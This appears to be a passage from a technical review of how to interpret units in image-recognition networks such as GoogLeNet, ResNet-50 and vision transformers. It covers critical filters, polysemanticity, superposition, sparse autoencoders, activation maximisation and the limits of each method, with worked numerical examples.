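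Concept counts like these underrate early layers because they count distinct concepts rather than readable filters. Ten units that all match "airplane" add only one to the count. The counts also miss filters whose meaning isn't on the list, such as those for curves at a particular angle. A similar program matched one unit in GoogLeNet's fifth layer most closely to a cat, though the unit seems to respond to whiskers that point left.

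Object detectors can be most common well before a network's final layers. Bau and colleagues examined a 15-layer image generator that turns random numbers into pictures of kitchens. The fifth layer matched the most objects and parts, with 19 units for whole objects and 41 for parts. A generator still has to turn objects into pixels, whereas a scene classifier can use them right up to its final decision.

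### Where the critical filters are

In Inception-v3, the 100 filters that contribute most to overall accuracy tend to be in the early layers, while the filters that matter most for a single class are more often in the deep layers. Ghorbani and Zou say this is consistent with the common view that early layers detect general features that every class needs and deep layers detect features specific to a few classes.

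The first half of this pattern is probably stronger than it looks. Convolutional networks usually have more filters in their later layers, so a random set of 100 filters would come mostly from those layers. Dividing the number of critical filters in each layer by the layer's total number of filters would show how concentrated they are.

The filters that matter most for individual classes may be less concentrated in the deep layers than they appear in the class rankings. These rankings leave out the 20% of filters that contribute most to overall accuracy, which tend to be in early layers. A ranking of all 17,216 filters for "zebra" might include several early ones.

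An alternative explanation for why the top overall filters lie in early layers is that an early filter feeds everything after it, so silencing it could do widespread damage whatever it detects.

Suppose one early filter responds to both texture and lighting, and another responds to lighting alone. The next layer subtracts the second from the first, which leaves the texture. If texture adds 0 or 1 to the first filter's output and lighting adds anything from 0 to 10 to both, then fixing the lighting filter's output at its average of 5 leaves an error of up to 5, much larger than the texture signal. Accuracy then falls for every class that depends on texture. A synthetic image made to maximise the lighting filter's output would be a plain bright patch, which correctly shows what the filter responds to but doesn't explain why accuracy fell so much.

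Under either explanation, we would expect critical filters in early layers, so the layer counts can't tell us which is right. Comparing filters within one early layer would help, because they all have the same position in the network. If position alone made filters critical, silencing any of them would reduce accuracy by about the same amount. The published counts cover only the top 100 filters, so they don't show how the other filters in those layers compare.

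Researchers could also silence random mixtures of an early layer's outputs, as Zhou and colleagues did in late layers. A random mixture has no particular meaning but affects the same later layers. If silencing a mixture reduced overall accuracy as much as silencing a typical filter whose output varies equally, then what the filter detects would matter little.

I suspect both explanations are partly right. Position can explain why removing early filters as a group does more damage, but most of Inception-v3's filters have values near zero, and I expect these include many early ones. The rival explanation is therefore another reason that a correct interpretation of a filter may not explain its importance.

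### Depth is a poor guide to whether people can read a unit

In their 2023 study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues compared each layer's position with people's average score at predicting its filters' activations. They found a strong relationship only in the two networks trained with CLIP's method, a ResNet and a vision transformer, where people did better on the later layers. If early filters were much easier to interpret, people should have done better on the early layers.

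This is good evidence against a strong rule that readability declines with depth, but the study was unlikely to detect higher readability in a network's earliest layers. The researchers left out the first convolutional layers because people can read those filters directly from their weights. In GoogLeNet, they sampled only from the Inception blocks, which excludes three of the five layers in the catalogue above.

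The layer averages are also noisy and could easily hide a modest trend. ResNet-50 has about 50 convolutional layers, and the researchers sampled from its normalisation layers too, so its 84 units average fewer than two per layer.

The task also measures how easily participants notice what several photographs have in common, which is different from whether a filter has a simple description. The common feature is fairly easy to notice if every photograph contains a dog's head, but hard if each contains a faint edge at 30 degrees somewhere in the picture. An early filter may therefore be hard to identify from photographs even if it has an exact description that a researcher can confirm with drawings.

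The two CLIP networks were trained on far more images than the ImageNet versions, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the extra data may make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder. But CLIP also trains on text instead of class labels, so the study can't separate the effect of the data from that of the training method.

### Curve detectors that no single filter showed

Cammarata and colleagues plotted the responses of the ten curve detectors by orientation and found two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" units, which each respond to curves at two very different orientations, partly explain the gaps.

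Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the same five layers with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations at one position, x, from a small number of features:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, a particular combination of filters, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. The constant b is the same for every image. Training penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the layers had filters.

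Some of the features were curve detectors at orientations that no single unit had covered. Gorton tested them with drawn curves, the earlier team's method, and found that they filled several of the gaps. One double-curve unit broke down mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. As the penalty on activity increased, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve ones grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature came from a flaw in the autoencoder and is not something the network represents.

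Mixed units also appeared in much earlier layers than the simple picture predicts. A second-layer unit that researchers could not classify for the catalogue split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. A small receptive field limits what a filter can respond to, but the filter can evidently still respond to several different features.

Gorton calls this a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count. She checked these examples more thoroughly than most are checked, looking at photographs from ten bands across each feature's range instead of only the strongest. However, an autoencoder with so many features could divide a smooth range of orientations more finely than the network does. A researcher could test whether GoogLeNet uses the new detectors by removing one and checking whether units for circles and spirals respond less to curves at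 that angle.

A feature's filters can also be spread across different branches or layers. GoogLeNet's Inception blocks consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch. When she trained an autoencoder on a whole block, even the feature most concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread over more than one layer. If this is common, a critical filter may be only one part of what the network uses, with the other parts in filters ranked much lower.

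### Measuring mixed responses by depth

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure how mixed a filter's responses are. For each filter in the last two of ResNet-50's four groups of layers, they took the 50 image patches that activate it most and sorted them into two to five clusters. They scored how well separated the clusters were, how closely they matched class labels, and how clearly each matched one phrase from a long list. They adjusted each score for chance and multiplied the three.

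The median score in the last group of filters was higher than the scores of three quarters of the filters in the group before it. Gupta and Kumar conclude that mixed responses emerge with depth, but they compared only two late groups, so the result can't show how the first layers differ from the rest.

The index may also measure how closely a filter is tied to classes, because part of the score rewards clusters that match class labels. Deep filters tend to be more closely tied to classes, so the score could rise with depth even if they were no more mixed than earlier ones. A second-layer filter that responds to both brightness gradients and colour contrasts would probably score low, because neither has much to do with any class.

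The adjustment for chance has a more basic problem. To estimate how well separated the clusters would be by chance, Gupta and Kumar say they rotated all the data points together at random. But a rotation leaves every distance between the points unchanged, so the rotated points should form exactly the same clusters. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that this part of the score perfectly separated real filters in the last group from the rotated data, which is hard to reconcile with the method they describe. The rankings also changed considerably with the number of patches. When they used 40 patches instead of 50, the rankings correlated at only about 0.4 with the main results. I wouldn't put much weight on the depth trend until someone repeats the analysis with early layers included.

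### Vision transformers

Some of the reasons early filters are easy to describe don't apply to vision transformers. Attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, starting in the first block, so an early unit isn't necessarily limited to a small patch. Researchers can still draw test images and trace weights, but they can no longer be sure that only a few pixels affect the unit.

The 2023 study included two vision transformers of the same design, and interpretability was much less strongly related to depth in the one trained on ImageNet than in the one trained with CLIP's method. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled only the layers that process each patch separately, not the attention layers. Their results give reason to doubt that early units in a transformer are generally easier to interpret, but they don't establish what the usual pattern is.

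## How a reading can be wrong when a unit is only partly understood

At every depth, some units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these units polysemantic. Examples are the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and the second-layer unit that responds to brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. Any short label for a polysemantic unit leaves something out, and the usual pictures can leave out the same thing.

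Suppose we run 50,000 photographs through a network and record one unit's activations. The unit's activation is 8 to 10 for 100 photographs of cats, 6 to 7.9 for 300 photographs of cars, and close to zero for the rest. The top 100 photographs all show cats, and a synthetic image would probably show one too, if the ascent finds the highest peak. A careful reader who saw only these images would label the unit "cats", yet three quarters of the photographs that excite it show cars. If the activations are spread evenly within each range, cars also account for about 70% of the unit's total activation.

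### Two units, three features

The most common explanation for such units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. A feature here is a property the network represents, such as the presence of a cat. In the table below, unit 1 is the cat-and-car unit. Three detectors in the next layer each combine it with a second unit, and ReLU turns negative results into zero.

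| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat detector (unit 1 − unit 2) | Car detector (unit 1 + unit 2 − 10) | Boat detector (unit 2 − unit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Cat on a boat | 9 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Two units can represent three features if only one feature is present at a time. An image of a cat on a boat produces an activation of 9 on both units, so only the car detector responds, although there is no car. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

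*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks and showed that a network can also compute with features stored this way. Superposition is harder to demonstrate in a real vision network because nobody has a list of the features the network represents. Klindt and colleagues found combinations of units that are easy to interpret, which they regard as consistent with superposition, and they report similar evidence from the visual cortex.

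A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer has two features and two units, but each feature is spread over both units, then each unit will respond to both features even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Gupta and Kumar mention noise during training as another possible cause of polysemanticity.

A varied set of top photographs does not prove that a unit is polysemantic, because the photographs may share a single property. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, distinguish superposition from composition, in which a network describes an object by combining units that each have their own meaning. For example, one unit could stand for "red" and another for "triangle". The top photographs for the "red" unit might show tomatoes, fire engines and telephone boxes, all of which are red. Photographs of cats and cars could also share a pattern of two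 bright round shapes side by side, which are eyes on the cats and headlights on the cars.

### Reading only the top of the range

The label "cats" fails in the example because it describes only activations above 8. Looking at photographs from the whole range exposes the mistake, but the sampling method matters. Nine photographs drawn at random from all 50,000 would probably be useless, since there is a 93% chance that none excites the unit. Nine drawn from the 400 that do excite it would include six or seven cars on average, and the chance of getting only cats is about three in a million. The researcher could also divide the range into bands, such as 6–7, 7–8, 8–9 and 9–10, and take a few photographs from each.

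Programs that look for polysemantic units can make the same mistake as people. Gupta and Kumar's index uses only the 50 image patches that activate a filter most, and they acknowledge that it may miss mixtures at moderate activations. For the cat-and-car unit, all 50 patches would come from photographs of cats.

This problem also affects the published readings of critical filters. Ghorbani and Zou showed five photographs from each end of a filter's range, so their pictures would miss a second pattern at intermediate activations. Mixed filters might be more common among critical filters than among others. Because Shapley values are additive, a filter that helps the network recognise both cats and cars gets credit for both, and could outrank a filter that is equally useful for cats but doesn't help with cars. This is a conjecture, but sampling images from the middle of each critical filter's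 range would be an easy way to start testing it.

### Finding one pattern among several

A unit can also respond equally strongly to two patterns. Activation maximisation from a random start then usually produces an image of only one of them, or a confusing blend of both. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly are more likely to show both patterns, but nine may be too few. If 90% of these photographs show one pattern, nine chosen at random will show only that pattern 39% of the time.

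Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, proposed making a separate synthetic image for each kind of photograph that excites a unit. They used a close relative of AlexNet, and their method has five steps:

1. Collect the photographs that excite the unit. For a class unit in the final layer, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class. For other units, they are the 1,000 most activating of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs.
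2. Record the activations that each photograph causes in one of the network's layers.
3. Use these activations to place the photographs on a plane, with similar ones close together, and divide them into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average image instead of from random noise.

For the class "grocery store", this produced pictures of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The units for cinemas and pool tables also gave several very different pictures. Nguyen and colleagues report that units at every level responded to several kinds of image, especially those in higher layers.

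The method would probably expose the cat-and-car unit, because the top 1,000 of 50,000 photographs would include all 300 cars. The cars would likely form separate clusters, and an ascent that starts from an average car image is more likely to reach the lower peak. Clustering only the top 50 photographs would fail with any clustering program.

A person still has to judge whether a unit's pictures show unrelated things. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten in advance, so even a unit with a single meaning gets ten pictures. Their pictures for "bell pepper" show red, yellow and green peppers, which look different but don't make the unit polysemantic. The ascent also starts from a blend of real photographs, so parts of the final picture may be left over from the blend without exciting the unit. A researcher could cover those parts and check whether the activation falls.

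### Naming something that was merely present

Once a reader has found the cars, there may be another problem. If nearly every car in the dataset is on a road, the unit may be responding to the road. Sampling more photographs won't settle this, and neither will clustering them. The researcher has to make images in which the two come apart:

| Edited image | If the unit detects cars | If the unit detects roads | If the unit needs both |
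|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | high | high | high |
| Car on a lawn | high | low | low |
| Empty road | low | high | low |

Cutting and pasting leaves unnatural edges that can themselves change an activation, so the researcher should also paste something irrelevant, such as a sofa, into the same places as a control. Edited images could also test whether eyes and headlights explain the mixture of cats and cars. If covering the eyes stops the unit responding to cats, and covering the headlights stops it responding to cars, the unit may have a single meaning.

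Gupta and Kumar used such edits on ten filters in the last group of layers in a ResNet-50. They first sorted the image patches that activated each filter most strongly into clusters. In one example, 54% of a filter's patches showed column-like structures and 46% showed foliage. Replacing the most activating patch in an image with another from the same cluster raised the filter's activation by an average of 0.15 relative to its typical range, while using a patch from an unrelated filter lowered the activation.

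They take this as evidence that the clusters show what causes the filter to respond. But pasting in a patch from the filter's other cluster also lowered the activation. If the filter responds to both columns and foliage, foliage should excite it too, especially since these patches were among the 50 that activated it most strongly. The drop needs some other explanation, such as a poor fit between the pasted patch and its new surroundings. Results from edited images therefore need controls before they can support a label.

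### Knowing what excites a unit but not what it does

Even a correct description of everything that excites a unit can be a poor guide to its role in the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *Position*. If a label predicts when a unit or feature is active, that is evidence of an association, but showing what the feature does requires an intervention, such as ablation.

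In the two-unit example, "cats and cars" is a complete description of unit 1. If we silence unit 1, a cat gives 0 on both units, and none of the three detectors responds. A car gives 0 on unit 1 and 7 on unit 2, so the car detector doesn't respond and the boat detector has an activation of 7. The network misses cats but mistakes cars for boats. We couldn't predict this from the description of unit 1 alone, because it also depends on unit 2 and on how the next layer combines the two units.

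*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) describes a similar case in a real network, a ResNet-18 adapted to ten ImageNet classes. The case involves a sparse autoencoder feature, which is a direction across many units rather than a single unit. The photographs that activate this feature most show churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes, so "towers" is a natural label. Weakening the feature made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected its recognition of churches. Flovik suggests that the network can recognise churches by other cues, such as stained glass and steeples, but depends on the column shape to recognise some older petrol pumps. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which may mean that the network had used towers as evidence against a chain saw.

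The intervention was less precise than removing a single feature, however. Flovik edited each weight w in the final layer by the rule

w′ = w × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is how much the feature contributes to the activation of the unit that the weight comes from, and α sets the strength of the edit. This weakens the units themselves, so any other feature that shares them becomes weaker too. Some of the effect on petrol pumps or chain saws may come from those other features.

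### Whether a synthetic image reflects normal behaviour

A synthetic image may also be misleading because the network processes it differently from a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in GoogLeNet, using units in the final layer because each one stands for a known class. A good synthetic image of a cat should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

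For each layer, similarity was measured as the rank correlation between the activations caused by two images, rescaled so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In many of those layers, a synthetic image of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of flowers or pizzas were. Similarity increased only in the last third.

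The experiment by Geirhos and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that synthetic images do not explain how networks process natural images. They tested one network, one method of making pictures and only final-layer units, so the results may not hold for a filter in the middle of the network. Some mismatch between how early layers respond to synthetic and natural images is harmless, because a picture can have unnatural colours and still show a cat's ears. But the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects, where a useful picture of a cat should resemble a real one. VITAL would probably do better on this test because it is designed to match activations in several layers, but that also makes a good score weaker evidence in its favour.

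Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images are unrelated to its normal behaviour. In one demonstration, they made the synthetic images for GoogLeNet's final-layer units show arbitrary pictures, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, they made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical images without changing the network's accuracy. Such tampering is unlikely to matter to a researcher who studies an ordinary published network, but it does matter to a regulator who has to audit a network that somebody else supplied. Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on synthetic images for such audits. Adding photographs may not solve the problem, because later work they cite also manipulated which photographs activate a unit most strongly.

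Their third argument is mathematical. If we know only the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, we may know very little about the images in between. Take two units that each depend on two pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

- Unit A = 0.9 × first pixel + 0.1 × second pixel
- Unit B = 0.1 × first pixel + 0.9 × second pixel

Units A and B both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so the two units have the same best and worst synthetic images. But when only the first pixel is white, A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.1. We therefore can't tell from the synthetic images even whether a unit's activation for that input is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

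Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of functions, including neural networks in general and those trained to fit data, the images that activate a unit most and least are not enough to predict its activation on a new image. Without further knowledge, no method of reading these two images can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the middle of the range. A guarantee requires strong assumptions, for example that the unit depends on a single number and does so linearly. If the unit's activation is known to change only slowly from one image to the next, the two images can at least show which extreme a new image is closer to.

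This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that synthetic images are reliable, but it does not show that they usually mislead. People in the occlusion experiment predicted activations somewhat better with them than without. The same argument applies when a reader looks only at the top and bottom photographs. Photographs from the whole range avoid much of the problem because they provide measurements between the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore what a unit might detect and other methods to confirm it.

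### Replacing units with sparse features

If a layer's features are spread over several units, one remedy is to look for the features directly instead of reading individual units. A sparse autoencoder does this by rebuilding a layer's activations from a few active features at a time, as in the search for GoogLeNet's missing curve detectors. In the two-unit example, it might find one direction for cats, (1, 0), one for boats, (0, 1), and one for cars, (0.71, 0.71). Each direction could then have a simple label.

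The penalty on activity makes the autoencoder separate the cars. It could rebuild the car activations, 7 and 7, from the cat and boat features with a strength of 7 each, for a total of 14. A dedicated car feature needs a strength of only 9.9, so adding one lowers the penalty.

The same preference can produce a feature that the network doesn't use. Suppose that unit 1 stands for "red" and unit 2 for "triangle". Red circles give activations of 9 and 0, blue triangles give 0 and 9, and red triangles give 7 and 7. These are the same numbers as before, so an autoencoder could again add a third feature for red triangles, even though both units already have clear meanings. The autoencoder receives only the layer's activations, which are identical in the two cases. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to examine how later layers use the units.

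The researcher also chooses the number of features and the strength of the penalty. A sparse autoencoder therefore gives one description of the layer, and others may fit the same activations about equally well.

### Whether combinations of units are easier to read and matter more

*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) compares 80 single units in a ResNet-50 with combinations of units. Its researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, a different method from a sparse autoencoder but with a similar aim. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that excite it most and approximated the layer's activations on them as

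A ≈ U × W

where each row of W is a combination of units, and U gives the strength of each combination in each photograph. No number in U or W can be negative. They kept the combination that was most often the strongest across the photographs.

Of the 560 people recruited for three versions of the two-photograph task, 393 passed the quality checks and were included in the analysis. In all three versions, people did significantly better with combinations than with single units, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. The second version made it harder to answer by elimination, because the photographs with low activations came from the same or similar classes as those with high activations. Scores for single units in the last group of layers fell sharply in this version, though the overall difference from the first version was not statistically significant.

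The better scores partly result from how the comparison works. The photographs for a combination come from the unit's own top 300, but the method selects the ones that share an activation pattern. Sorting mixed photographs into groups usually makes each group look more alike, whether or not the network uses the groups. The researchers say their task measures how visually coherent the photographs are, and they do not claim that a high score means people understand the feature.

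They also tested whether the network depends more on combinations than on single units, by setting one or the other to zero and measuring how far the class score fell, averaged over the 300 photographs. The score fell significantly further for combinations, except in one part of the ResNet-50, and the difference grew with depth.

This difference is hard to interpret, though, because the test favours combinations. Setting a combination to zero changes many units, while silencing a unit changes only one. A fairer test would match each unit with a combination whose removal changes the layer's activations by the same total amount. Combinations do seem easier to recognise from their pictures, but the evidence that they matter more to the network's decisions is less convincing.

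### Tests of sparse autoencoders in vision networks

In Flovik's experiments, suppressing a sparse autoencoder's main "church" feature in the ResNet-18 reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. A similar edit worked in a vision transformer. The test was favourable, though, because the autoencoder took its input from the layer just before the class scores, where the network has already largely separated ten very different classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, classes shared more features and the side effects were larger. Flovik also reports that two rival methods suppressed classes about as well.

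Chiaburu and colleagues note that vision researchers often judge an autoencoder only by how well it rebuilds the activations, how few features are active at once, or how little the features' directions overlap. An autoencoder can do well on all three measures and still produce features that people can't understand. Chiaburu and colleagues cite some studies that found sparse features easier to interpret than single units, and several from 2025 and 2026 that found these features unstable or fragile.

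Their own tests covered three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer) and three sets of photographs. The standard measures did not correlate with the predicted-activation score described earlier or with one another, even though some of them are meant to capture interpretability. Which of two autoencoders looks better can therefore depend on the measure, so a report that sparse features are "more interpretable" needs to say which measure it used.

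Joshi and colleagues cite research on language models in which scores based on predicted activations were high even for random structure. A vision study could guard against this by training a second autoencoder on a network with random weights and reporting its score too. If the two scores were similar, the label would show little about what the trained network had learned.

Sparse features can also be misread in these ways. Flovik's tower feature shows that a good description of a feature may not explain which classes depend on it, and Colin and colleagues (2026) found sparse features that people named confidently but wrongly. Sampling the full range of activations, editing images and silencing the feature are as necessary for sparse features as for single units.

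### The case for single units

*Local vs distributed representations* suggests that interpreting single units may be no more meaningful than interpreting arbitrary directions. Network Dissection found that random mixtures of units match far fewer named concepts than single units do, which counts against this. Bau and colleagues also tried partial mixtures, which became steadily less interpretable the further they were from the original units. Training therefore seems to make single units more interpretable than arbitrary directions. One plausible reason is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the network treats a unit differently from a mixture.

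Single units can be easier to interpret than random combinations of units but harder to interpret than carefully chosen combinations. A comparison that favours single units therefore doesn't contradict one that favours combinations.

Units also have the practical advantage of being part of the network itself, so everyone who studies the same network studies the same units, whereas sparse features depend on the autoencoder's settings. A researcher can trace a unit's weights to the units before and after it, as in the work on curve detectors, and can silence it without an autoencoder. Sparse features come from an approximation of the activations, so no feature will describe a part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, even if the network's accuracy depends on it.

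Another reason to begin with the unit when studying critical filters is that Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley values measure the contributions of filters rather than those of sparse features. If a filter takes part in several features, its value can't be assigned to any one of them, so a researcher who switches to sparse features has to measure their contributions separately. Before silencing any feature, the researcher should also replace the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure the change in accuracy, because any loss at that step comes from the autoencoder's errors, not from silencing features.
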